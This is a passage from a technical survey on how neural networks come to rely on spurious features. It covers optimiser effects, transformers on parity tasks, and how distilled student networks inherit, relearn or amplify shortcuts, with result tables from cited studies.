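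In the pixel experiment, Adam also did worse than SGD when the pixel was faint, so it has no general advantage. Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, found that the number of inputs a shortcut occupies can also matter. AdamW is a common version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly at each step instead of adding a penalty on large weights (an L2 penalty) to the loss. Ortega trained a small network to separate handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s, with a shortcut that was right 95% of the time in training. The shortcut occupied either 4 extra inputs, like a coloured patch, or 196, like a faint tint, and its vector had the same length in both cases. The table gives accuracy when the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, with all the networks compared at the same training loss.

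| Training method | Shortcut on 4 inputs | Shortcut on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with L2 penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam with L2 penalty | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |
| SGD with a cap on each weight | 76.4% | 20.8% |

The two shortcuts are mathematically the same problem for SGD. AdamW behaves roughly as if each weight had a maximum size $B$, which limits a hidden unit's response to $2B$ for the 4-input shortcut and $14B$ for the 196-input one. Capping the weights under SGD reproduced both effects (last row), which supports this explanation. Adam with an ordinary L2 penalty had no clear advantage on either version, so the form of weight decay can matter more than the adaptive steps.

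Even on this one small task, AdamW's disadvantage on the spread-out shortcut disappeared when the shortcut was twice as strong, and the differences shrank to 9 points or less when the shortcut was right only 90% of the time. In a deep network, later layers also recombine the inputs, so one can't tell from the pixels alone how a background is spread across the weights.

### Transformers and simpler networks

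Depth and nonlinearity strengthen the preference for available features, as described earlier, and the type of network also affects it. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared a transformer with a fully connected network on noisy parities. Each feature is whether a hidden half of a bit string contains an odd or even number of 1s (its parity). Adding bits makes the feature less available, and flipping some of the answers makes it less predictive.

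The transformer handled flipped labels better because it tended to memorise them less. The fully connected network learned long, reliable parities better and gained more from extra data. A strong simplicity bias is therefore useful when labels are noisy but harmful when the core feature is complex. However, the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

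In one experiment, five short features were each right 60% of the time and a sixth was always right. With 8,000 examples, the fully connected network and the transformer both fitted almost all the training data but usually failed to use the reliable feature when that feature had ten or more bits. When Paren supplied new examples at every step, the fully connected network improved, as the compression theory would suggest, but the transformer often got worse.

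A simpler test suggests why. Paren gave the transformer a single noiseless feature, the parity of 18 bits, and 10,000 training steps. Test accuracy was 53.7% with 2,400 examples, 75.7% with 8,000 and 50.1% with 80,000. The network had memorised the smallest dataset, but it had learned nothing from the largest, where even its training accuracy was only 50.6%. With ten times as many steps, it scored 100% on the same 80,000 examples, so the more varied data had slowed learning but not prevented it. The compression theory concerns which rule compresses the data most, and a network may not find that rule in the training time available.

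### Image tasks that gain from a stronger bias

Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models after adjusting their bias. They smoothed the ResNets as before and rescaled the normalisation layers of a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, a stronger bias raised ResNet-50's average accuracy across the original test set and two newer ones from 90.7% to 92.1%, but lowered its accuracy on images altered by a standard adversarial attack from 41.2% to 26.6%. The best setting therefore depends on which kind of robustness a developer needs.

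Results on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs whose test set includes new camera locations, are harder to interpret. A slightly stronger bias raised ResNet-50's F1 score (which counts both missed animals and false identifications) from 42.5 to 46.2 at familiar locations, but its score at new ones went from 27.4 to 27.0. ResNet-101's score rose at both. Changing the vision transformer's bias in either direction raised its score at new locations by about 2 points, which is poor evidence for Chang and colleagues' conclusion that it needs a weaker bias on this dataset. None of these tests isolates a known spurious feature.

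### When to weaken the bias

Weakening the simplicity bias is worth trying when the core feature is harder to learn than the spurious one and the spurious feature fails on enough training examples for the core feature to be useful, as in MNIST-CIFAR with a 95% correlation. Weakening the bias is a bad idea when the core feature is the easier one, or when the data contain complicated cues that hold only in a few places. With a small or noisy dataset, a network with a weaker bias may also memorise more.

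Developers often don't know which of these cases they are in, so they need to compare optimisers by worst-group accuracy and check whether the network already encodes the core feature. On Waterbirds, switching from SGD to Adam raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.5 points, far less than Kirichenko and colleagues gained by retraining the last layer. When a pretrained network encodes the core feature as well as it does here, retraining the last layer is a better first step than changing the optimiser.

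## Inherited, relearned or amplified: how a student comes to use a spurious feature

A student network has its own simplicity bias, and it may train on data in which a spurious feature predicts the answer. It can then learn to rely on that feature whether or not its teacher does.

### Three routes and how to tell them apart

A student inherits a spurious feature when the teacher's outputs depend on the feature and the student learns that dependence. It relearns the feature when the teacher's outputs do not depend on it but the feature still predicts those outputs on the transfer data, or predicts the hard labels if the student also trains on them. It amplifies the feature when the teacher relies on it and the student relies on it more.

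In a small model, a student can inherit, relearn or amplify a spurious feature. As before, $b$ is the background and $c$ is the bird, each $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and a network classifies an image as a waterbird when its weighted sum of the two is positive. The student starts with zero weights and trains only on the teacher's outputs. Each gradient step changes the student's output twice as much through the background as through the bird.

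| Teacher | Background in the transfer data | Student after training | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4c$ | Independent of the bird | $4c$ | None |
| $3c + b$ | Independent of the bird | $3c + b$ | Inherited |
| $4c$ | Always matches the bird | $1.33c + 2.67b$ | Relearned |
| $3c + b$ | Always matches the bird | $1.33c + 2.67b$ | Amplified |

When background and bird always match in the transfer data, both teachers output 4 for every waterbird and −4 for every landbird, so they produce the same student. That student outputs $1.33 - 2.67 = -1.33$ for a waterbird on land, which is wrong, although both teachers would classify it correctly.

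The basic test is to change only the feature, for example by putting the same bird on a different background, and measure how much each network's output changes. If the student's output changes and the teacher's doesn't, the student relearned the feature. If both change, the student may have inherited the feature, or it may have relearned it because the feature still predicts the teacher's outputs on biased transfer data. To distinguish these cases, researchers can retrain the student on transfer data in which the feature is independent of the label. Any remaining reliance on the feature must come from the teacher. They can also keep the biased data and use an equally accurate teacher that ignores the feature. To test whether the hard labels are responsible, they can remove them from the loss and check whether reliance falls.

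Amplification is harder to establish because it requires comparing how strongly the teacher and student rely on the feature. A more confident student has larger logits, so its output changes more when the background changes, even if it weighs bird and background in the same proportion as the teacher. The drop in accuracy when the background changes is a safer measure. The comparison also needs a student of the same size trained on hard labels alone, since small networks may rely on the feature more than large ones with or without a teacher.

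### Why agreement does not ensure the same reasons

The case for expecting students to relearn features has three premises:

1. Output matching trains the student only to agree with the teacher on the transfer data.
2. On those data, several features can produce the same outputs.
3. The student has its own simplicity bias, so it tends to use the easiest of these features.

A student can therefore agree with its teacher on every transfer example and still use a different feature. Whether it does depends on the data and the training.

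Students often fail even to give the same answers as their teachers. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled networks into students with the same architecture, which could in principle copy their teachers exactly. With a small network for handwritten digits and enough images for distillation, teacher and student agreed on over 99% of test images. With ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even with 50,000 extra synthetic images. Students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher almost as much, so some of the agreement arose only because both networks were accurate.

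When a student fails to match its teacher, either the transfer data did not determine the teacher's function or gradient descent failed to find it. Stanton and colleagues found more evidence for the second explanation. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, the best way of varying the transfer images raised the student's agreement with the teacher on test images only from 84.5% to 86%. In a simpler experiment with ResNet-20s, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. It reached nearly 100% only when the student's initial weights were partway towards the teacher's final weights.

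This optimisation failure differs from the problem in the argument above, where the student matches its teacher perfectly on the transfer data. The test images also came from the same distribution as the training images, so the disagreements don't show which features the networks used.

### Relearning a feature the teacher ignores

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, tested the other two premises more directly. Their teachers were ImageNet networks, and the students had to distinguish only five kinds of wading bird. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of some transfer images, using a different digit for each kind of bird. The digits in the test images were random. The table shows results for students trained only on the teacher's outputs.

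| Teacher and student | Teacher's accuracy | Student, no digits | Student, digits on half the images | Student, digits on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | 97.2–98.0% | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% |
| WideResNet101 to a mobile network | 98.0–98.4% | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% |
| Vision transformer to a smaller model | 99.6% | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% |

The digits barely affected the teachers' accuracy, but in two of the three set-ups, students trained with a digit on every image did little better than the 20% expected from guessing. They did this poorly even though the researchers chose the training settings using images with random digits, which should have favoured students that did not rely on the digits.

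For the ResNet18 pair, Chormai and colleagues also changed the digit alone, then blanked out other parts of the image one at a time. The teacher's output depended mainly on the bird and the student's mainly on the digit, so the student had relearned the digit. The 90.8% without digits shows that it could have learned the birds instead, so its own bias toward the easier feature must have contributed.

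When only half the transfer images had digits, the students had to use the bird to classify the other half. But no digit contradicted the bird, so a student could still follow the digit when one was present without increasing its loss. Images that lack the spurious feature are therefore less useful for teaching a student to ignore it than images in which it points to the wrong answer.

Backgrounds can have the same effect. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) distilled students from a teacher trained to look at the bird, using images in which the background always matched the bird. On test images where the two conflicted, the teacher was right 61.2% of the time and four students only 20.5% to 27.5%. The reported agreement rates imply that, of the images the teacher got right, the students got 61% to 70% wrong by giving the answer that matched the background.

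### When soft labels reveal the teacher's feature

One objection to the argument is that soft labels contain more information than hard ones, so fewer features can reproduce them. Suppose a teacher's logit for "waterbird" exceeds its logit for "landbird" by 6 when the bird is half hidden and by 10 when it is clear. If the background looks the same in both images, a student that uses only the background can at best predict the average, 8, and is wrong by 2 each time. It has to use the bird to do better. With hard labels, both images are labeled "waterbird", and the background is enough to predict that perfectly.

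For linear models, this advantage can be decisive. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, point out that many linear classifiers can fit the same hard labels. But if a linear student with $m$ inputs matches the teacher's logits on $m+1$ suitably independent examples, it must have the teacher's weights. In the small model above, the examples were not independent, because $b$ always equalled $c$ and every image gave the same equation. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) shows that in a linear model started near zero, an extra transfer example never worsens the student's approximation of the teacher. However, the example doesn't improve the approximation if it only repeats the correlation.

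Soft labels also help only if the teacher's confidence varies enough to affect training. At a temperature of 1, the logit differences of 6 and 10 become probabilities of 0.998 and 0.99995, which are almost the same target. At a temperature of 4, they become 0.82 and 0.92.

*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) shows that soft labels can pass on a teacher's memorised labels even for examples the student never sees. The teachers memorised random labels, so a student could not work out the labels of unseen examples from any pattern in the data. In one task with three classes, a student trained on the teacher's soft labels for 60% of the examples got about 50% of the rest right, compared with about 30%, no better than guessing, when trained on hard labels. In some other tasks, enough soft labels let the student recover the teacher's entire function. In experiments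 with small transformers on modular addition, students trained at a temperature of 10 could match even a teacher that had not learned the general rule. At a temperature of 0.1, the choice of teacher no longer affected the students' performance.

Results from more realistic data are less consistent. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, distilled two equally accurate teachers into small students that identify web services from encrypted traffic. Compared with a student trained without a teacher, each student's scores moved slightly towards those of its own teacher at a temperature of 4, but not measurably at a temperature of 1. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, found that raising the temperature reduced transfer.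 Their loss, as written, omits the $T^2$ factor that preserves the teacher's influence at high temperatures, which may explain at least part of the difference.

Soft labels are therefore most useful when the teacher's confidence varies in ways the spurious feature cannot predict, the temperature preserves that variation, and training lasts long enough for the student to fit it. Chormai and colleagues' student models had soft labels for five classes and still relied on the digits. Once a student could predict most of each teacher output from the digit, the remaining error was probably too small to make it learn the bird, as in gradient starvation.

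### Every combination of three features

Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, define successful transfer by what happens when features change. They describe an image by a list of hidden settings $z$, such as the object's shape and background, which a function $g$ turns into the image. A set of settings $I$ is a mechanism of model $f$ on that image if

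$$f(g(z')) = f(g(z)) \quad \text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I = z_I.$$

The output depends only on the settings in $I$. Two models share mechanisms if the same changes leave their predictions unaffected. Transfer succeeds if teacher and student also produce the same outputs on the changed images.

The last requirement matters because two networks can share mechanisms and still disagree. For example, networks that compute $5b + 2c$ and $2b + 5c$ both respond to bird and background, but they give opposite answers whenever the two conflict. We also have to use the smallest valid set $I$ to identify which features the model needs, because adding settings to $I$ always gives another valid mechanism.

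For their main experiment, Wu and colleagues built images with up to three features that indicated the class: a CIFAR-10 photograph, a Fashion-MNIST picture of clothing joined to it, and a box of random pixels whose position on the photograph depended on the class. Using one, two or all three features gives seven datasets. They paired every teacher dataset with every transfer dataset, in 49 combinations, and tested each student on all seven kinds of image. Teachers and students were ResNet-18s, and the students received no hard labels.

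With output matching, a student learned the box almost perfectly and neglected the clothing when both the teacher's training data and the transfer images contained the box. The teacher had the same preference, so we can't tell from this result alone whether the student inherited it or relearned it from the data. A second experiment separates the two explanations. When the teacher had seen the box but no clothing, and the transfer images contained both, the student could learn to classify the clothing, which the teacher could not have passed on directly. The teacher used the box to give correct answers, and the student learned the clothing by using those answers as labels.

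Jacobian matching adds a penalty for differences in how the two networks' outputs respond to small changes in each pixel:

$$\|J_{\text{student}}(x) - J_{\text{teacher}}(x)\|^2.$$

The Jacobian $J$ is the table of these responses. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) shows that matching Jacobians is equivalent to ordinary distillation with noise added to the inputs. In the small model, the Jacobian-matching penalty would favor $c$ over $b$, because a teacher that computes $4c$ does not respond to $b$.

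The penalty had only a subtle effect on Wu and colleagues' images. Students trained with it were less likely to learn features that appeared only in the transfer data, and did somewhat better on some features that appeared only in the teacher's data. Their outputs moved closer to the teacher's when the two datasets were the same, but further away when the datasets differed. The effect may have been small because the penalty covers only tiny changes to an image, whereas moving or removing a box is a large change.

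Contrastive matching trains the student so that a small extra module can tell whether a pair of teacher and student activations, taken just before the last layer, came from the same image. This brought the student's outputs closest to the teacher's and greatly reduced reliance on the box when only one of the two datasets contained it. When both did, the student could still learn the box. The method also trained slowly and had an accuracy penalty of around 40%, so the student may have relied less on the box partly because it had learned less of everything. Wu and colleagues stopped all students after a fixed number of passes, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

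Another experiment tested how many exceptions to a spurious feature a student needs in order to learn the intended rule. The inputs were strings of bits, the label was the parity of one group of bits, and the teacher had learned this rule. In some fraction of the transfer examples, a simpler feature, the parity of a few other bits, also matched the label. Both fully connected students and small transformers eventually learned the harder rule at every fraction tested below 100%, but took longer as the fraction rose. At 100% they never learned it. Jacobian matching sped up learning for the fully connected students.

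These experiments used the same architecture for teacher and student, and Wu and colleagues caution that each loss's effects vary between datasets. The results are good evidence that students can relearn features under output matching, but weaker evidence for choosing one of the other losses.

### What students do inherit

Students also learn a good deal from their teachers that isn't in the transfer data. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with randomly altered colours, and it then gave the same answer to an image and a recoloured copy 92.5% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained without a teacher or altered colours did so 71.3% of the time. Distilling the ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18, still without altered colours, raised the figure to 82.1%, which closed about half the gap. The figure was considerably lower when the teacher had not trained on altered colours, so soft labels alone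 don't explain the improvement.

This shows that a student can partly inherit a teacher's insensitivity to a feature from the teacher's outputs alone. However, colour varies within most ImageNet classes, so a student could not have reproduced the teacher's outputs by relying on colour, whereas Chormai and colleagues' students could do so by relying on the digits.

A student can also inherit its teacher's weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues altered images to fool a ResNet-50 teacher. These images fooled a ResNet-18 trained without the teacher 44.2% of the time, and distilled ResNet-18s 48% to 52% of the time. Distillation caused no such increase when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network. In another experiment, the teacher classified faces by gender and was less accurate for one racial group. The student's training data had a racial mix chosen to produce roughly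 equal accuracy across groups, and a student trained on the same data without the teacher was roughly fair. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy, but by less for the group that the teacher handled badly, so the student probably inherited this difference from the teacher.

Mason-Williams and colleagues looked for inheritance in over 4,000 models. They compared distilled students with networks that had the same initial weights but no teacher, and with students trained on equal probabilities for every class instead of a teacher's outputs. The distilled students were often only slightly more similar to their teachers than these controls were. Where distillation increased similarity substantially, it raised agreement more on examples the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since accurate networks already agree on most examples the teacher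 gets right. Even so, the errors a teacher makes because of a spurious feature could be among those that pass most readily to students.

A teacher may also have a spurious feature to pass on even if few of its training examples contain it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that very simple shortcuts influenced learning when they appeared in only 5% of the teacher's positive examples.

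### Testing for amplification

Abbasi measured how much teachers and students relied on the same planted feature. The feature had eight possible values, and each of the 102 web services corresponded to one of them, so it narrowed down the answer without determining it. In training, the feature took the correct value with a set probability and a random value otherwise. Reliance is the difference between the F1 scores, averaged over the services, in tests with the correct value and tests with a wrong one.

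| Probability of the correct value | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's reliance | 0.037 | 0.103 | 0.800 |
| Reliance of a student trained on hard labels | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.945 |
| Distilled student's reliance | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.870 |

At 0.9, the distilled student relied on the feature almost twice as much as its teacher. The student trained on hard labels (middle row) relied on it nearly as much as the distilled student at 0.9, and more at 1.0. The extra reliance therefore came mainly from the student's small size (about 101,000 parameters against the teacher's 2.3 million) rather than from distillation.

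Abbasi then removed the feature from the student's inputs, so the student could not use it. A student whose teacher had learned to rely on the feature was still more overconfident than one whose teacher had trained without it, and its calibration error was 0.0086 higher. A teacher's reliance on a spurious feature can thus make a student more overconfident even when the student cannot use the feature.

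These results don't rule out that distillation itself amplifies a student's use of spurious features. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) proves that, in linear regression, distillation can exaggerate gradient descent's preference for the top eigendirections of the data.

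## Why a student can exaggerate its teacher's preference

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues, attributes the exaggeration to both networks training for a limited time. The teacher stops before it has fully learned the slow eigendirections, so its outputs contain too little of them. The student learns from those outputs, is slow along the same directions, and also stops early, so its own outputs contain even less of them.

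### The effect in two directions

In the proof, teacher and student are linear models that learn each eigendirection at its own rate, as described earlier, so a teacher that stops at time $T$ has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda T}$ of a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. The student trains on the same inputs for a time $t$, with the teacher's outputs in place of the labels, and learns a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of what the teacher learned. Measured against the original labels, the student has therefore learned

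$$(1-e^{-\lambda T})(1-e^{-\lambda t}).$$

Suppose an easy direction has an eigenvalue of 1, a hard one has an eigenvalue of 0.1, and the teacher stops at $T=3$.

| Model | Easy direction | Hard direction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher when it stops, at 3 | 0.950 | 0.259 |
| Teacher earlier, at 2.33 | 0.903 | 0.208 |
| Student at 3 | 0.903 | 0.067 |
| Student at 30 | 0.950 | 0.246 |

The fair comparison is between the two middle rows, where both models have learned 0.903 of the easy direction. The student has learned only 0.067 of the hard one, about a third of what the teacher had learned at that point. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the student has always learned less of the harder direction in this comparison, for any two directions with different eigenvalues and any finite training times.

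The gap closes as the student keeps training. By $t=30$ the student has nearly caught up, and in the limit it matches the teacher's 0.950 and 0.259 exactly, so it inherits the teacher's preference without exaggerating it. The student also doesn't exaggerate the preference if the teacher trains without limit, because the teacher's outputs then equal the labels. In this model, the exaggeration comes entirely from finite training.

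### From eigendirections to spurious features

The theorem is about eigendirections, which need not be spurious. But Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts in biased data tend to lie along eigendirections with large eigenvalues. The two results suggest that a student could rely on a shortcut more than its teacher does. This is an inference that neither paper tests, since the theorem's paper did not measure spurious features and Lim and colleagues did not train students.

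The earlier two-feature model of bird and background shows how a student could exaggerate its teacher's preference. Learning is slow along the eigendirection that separates bird from background, so a model trained on the labels starts to classify the minority examples correctly only at time 2.2.

Suppose a teacher stops training at time 4. Its output is 0.98 of the target on majority images and 0.21 on minority images, so it classifies both correctly. A student that trains on these outputs for the same length of time reaches 0.98 and −0.11, so it misclassifies the minority images. It has to train until time 7.3 to get them right, more than three times as long as it would with the labels. If the teacher had stopped before time 2.2, the student would never get them right.

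### Evidence from neural networks

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear model, a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher, which is called self-distillation, and also the same initial weights. They picked random pairs of eigenvectors of the input data and plotted how the first layer's weights grew along each. In almost every pair, the student favoured the stronger direction more than the teacher did.

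This extends the result to cross-entropy and ordinary step sizes, but the test was small. The fully connected network was trained on only 128 images, and the researchers judged the trajectories by eye. The results were mixed in a hidden layer of the convolutional network, and in four pairs the student's preference was weaker than the teacher's. The directions were also pixel patterns, which need not correspond to a feature such as a background.

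The researchers compared teacher and student confidence across more than 20 combinations of dataset and architecture. For each example, they took the probability $p$ that each model gave to the teacher's top answer, converted it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and plotted the student's value against the teacher's. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the points would lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For a ResNet-56 distilled into another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the slope was 1.22 on the quarter of test images where the teacher was least confident. So where the teacher was unsure, the student was usually even less sure.

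The slope on such test images was above 1 in every image experiment, including those where the student had a different architecture from the teacher. The pattern in text models was different and less reliable. Students were more confident than their teachers on examples where the teacher was already confident, but the slope on those examples exceeded 1 in only seven of 12 experiments.

Training the CIFAR-100 student for 2.3 times as long did not remove the exaggeration, although enough training should remove it in a linear model. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the student may need far more training, or may have reached a point from which gradient descent cannot improve its match to the teacher. Limited training time is therefore proven to cause exaggeration only in the linear model, though it plausibly does so in real networks too.

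### Wrong labels and rare groups

An experiment meant to connect confidence with eigendirections used CIFAR-100 with random wrong labels on 20% of the training images. Networks fit such labels mainly through slow directions, so the theory predicts that a student will fit them even less well than its teacher. As predicted, the teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels, and the student had even less. The student's test accuracy was 72.7%, compared with the teacher's 69.8%.

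Here the exaggeration was useful, because the slow directions mostly held errors. But the fast directions also fit correctly labeled exceptions badly, such as a landbird on water, and gradient descent doesn't distinguish these from wrong labels. The process that helps a student ignore mistakes could therefore make it less accurate on minority groups, even while its average accuracy could rise.

Self-distillation also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 with its original labels, from 72.5% to 74.6%. It did not improve accuracy on ImageNet, where the ResNet-18 teacher classified only 78% of its training images correctly. Nagarajan and colleagues think that such a teacher has not yet learned some important directions, and that distillation holds the student back further. In a controlled test on CIFAR-100, distillation helped when the teacher had fitted the whole training set and hurt when it had fitted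 only half. Switching the student to hard labels partway through training helped with the half-fitted teacher but hurt with the fully fitted one.

### When the inference could fail

The core feature may lie on the top direction. If the task is to name a digit's colour, for example, the digit's shape is the slow feature, and a student that exaggerates its teacher's preference will rely on shape even less. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) found that distilled students used about 60 features per image, compared with 71 for networks trained without a teacher. These features were useful for classification and not just common background patterns. However, the teacher used about 59, so the students relied on roughly as few features as the teacher did, but no fewer.

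A large eigenvalue also doesn't guarantee a large influence on the finished model. In the clustered data that Lim and colleagues analyse, moving a cluster's centre further from zero raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, since a larger input needs a smaller weight to produce the same output. Their conclusion that shortcuts are fast to learn and influential assumes that the centres are about equally far from zero.

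The theorem also requires the teacher and student to train on the same inputs. If the transfer images in the two-feature example instead pair birds and backgrounds at random, the student's output on minority images after a training time of 4 is 0.20, almost the same as the teacher's 0.21. The slow direction was slow only because bird and background nearly always agreed, so random pairing removes most of the exaggeration.

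With enough new transfer data, distillation can even help a student learn slow directions. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear regression when the teacher's eigenvalues fall off more slowly than the student's. Suppose a slow direction has an eigenvalue of 0.5 for the teacher and 0.1 for the student, and the labelled examples run out at time 3. From the labels, the teacher learns 0.78 of this direction and the student learns 0.26. If the student instead trains on the teacher's outputs for new, unlabelled inputs until time 30, it learns 0.74. In a simulation with 2,000 labelled examples and 500,000 labelled only by the teacher, the student's error came close to the teacher's.

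This agrees with the earlier theorem, which also predicts that a student approaches its teacher as it trains longer. The student benefits only if the teacher has learned the slow directions better than the student could have from the labels. Wu and colleagues also prove that if a teacher cannot represent part of the target that the student could have learned, the student will not learn that part from the teacher, even with unlimited transfer data.

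### Repeated self-distillation

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, had already proved a similar result without gradient descent. Their model is the simplest function, under a chosen penalty, whose error on the training targets stays within a fixed tolerance. Its outputs then become the targets for the next round. Each round multiplies the component along a direction with eigenvalue $d$ by

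$$\frac{d}{d+c},$$

where $c$ is positive and depends on the tolerance. With $c=0.1$, one fit keeps 0.91 of a direction with an eigenvalue of 1 and 0.50 of one with an eigenvalue of 0.1. After five fits the figures are 0.62 and 0.03, so the ratio between them has grown from about 2 to about 20. In the full model $c$ rises as the targets shrink, which makes the imbalance grow faster. Eventually the targets are so small that a function that always outputs zero is within the tolerance.

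In experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy on the original training labels fell with each round of self-distillation, while test accuracy first rose and then declined. The first rounds probably removed directions that had fitted noise, and later rounds removed useful ones. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) proves that, for some linear regression problems, several carefully tuned rounds can reduce test error by a factor as large as the number of input dimensions compared with the best single round.

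Mobahi and colleagues argue that early stopping, which they model as a looser tolerance, has the opposite effect to distillation. Nagarajan and colleagues reply that under gradient descent, distillation strengthens the effect of early stopping. The disagreement is partly about the baseline. In the formula above, a looser tolerance raises $c$ and so favours the stronger direction more than a tight fit does. But a single fit can favour it by at most the ratio of the eigenvalues, which is 10 in this example, while repeated rounds can exceed that ratio.

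### Students that get worse where the teacher is weak

In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) asked whether distillation helps every class. They compared each distilled student with a network of the same depth trained on hard labels, using ImageNet. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Teacher | Student | All classes | Worst ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
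| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | +0.39 | −0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | +0.39 | −2.05 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | −0.09 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | −0.13 | −3.80 |

The worst classes lost accuracy in every case, even when the average improved. The largest loss occurred when the teacher and student were the same size, so a difference in size cannot be the only cause.

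To find out why, the researchers used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. They sorted the classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave a wrong class a higher probability than the correct one, and the student was generally less accurate than the teacher. The student had learned the teacher's confident mistakes and added to them. Distillation raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the worst ten classes from 2.3% to 0.9%.

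Lukasik and colleagues then made the student rely more on hard labels for classes where the teacher did badly on held-out images. This raised average accuracy to 48.6% and accuracy on the worst ten classes to 4.2%. Weights set per class would not protect the minority groups in Waterbirds, because each class there contains both a majority and a minority group.

Distillation does not always harm the weakest classes. The worst class improved by 0.9 and 3.3 points on the ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, respectively, and it also improved on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. So rarity alone doesn't predict harm, and a class may be easy to learn from a few examples.

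Another of their experiments used census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees and do not use gradient descent. A student can evidently lose accuracy on small groups for reasons unrelated to how fast gradient descent learns each eigendirection.

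### Students that are too small

A small student may be unable to represent what its teacher has learned. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a two-class problem, that a low-capacity student can learn only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it can represent. More training does not help it learn the rest, whereas in the linear theory more training would eventually close the gap.

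Suppose a student can detect the background but not the bird, and its teacher ignores the background completely. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the transfer images, the student minimises its squared error by giving the background a weight of 0.9. It then gets every minority image wrong. Limited capacity can therefore make a student learn a spurious feature that its teacher doesn't use.

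In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), Cho and Hariharan proposed capacity as the explanation for a different finding, that larger and more accurate teachers did not always produce better students. The students matched the largest teachers least closely. Nagarajan and colleagues object that distillation can also hurt on ImageNet when the student is the same size as its teacher. Capacity is therefore not the whole explanation, but it could still matter when the student is much smaller.

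In Abbasi's planted-feature experiment, the small students relied on the spurious feature more than the large teacher did, whether or not they were trained with distillation. This is the clearest evidence that model size affects reliance on spurious features.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) compared teachers and students of several sizes on text and images. It measured the spurious gap, which is accuracy on ordinary test data minus accuracy on data where the spurious feature misleads. Under standard training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one widened the smallest student's gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Students generally matched their teachers best when the two were similar in size. Across the experiments, distillation mostly raised accuracy on ordinary data and left accuracy on the misleading data almost unchanged, so a wider gap doesn't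 necessarily mean that a student has become worse on the misleading data.

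## What happens when a robust teacher is distilled on biased data

Distilling from a debiased teacher usually makes a small student much more robust than standard training does, even when the transfer data contain the spurious correlation. But the student still tends to do worse than its teacher on the worst group, and debiasing the student directly often works about as well as distillation. How much of the teacher's robustness the student keeps depends heavily on whether it also trains on the hard labels, and probably on how often the spurious feature points to the wrong label in the transfer data.

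### The effect of the hard labels

Lee and Lee trained large teachers with group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method for minimising the loss on the worst group, and then distilled the teachers into smaller students on the same biased data. They distilled ResNet-50s into ResNet-18s for images, and BERT models into DistilBERT for text. All the students started from pretrained weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The weight on the teacher's outputs is $a$, so only the students at $a=0.5$ also trained on hard labels.

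| Dataset | Teacher | Student, $a=1$ | Student, $a=0.5$ | Student, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8% | 84.9% | 67.9% | 33.8% |
| CelebA | 90.7% | 84.4% | 62.0% | 44.1% |
| CivilComments | 78.9% | 74.0% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
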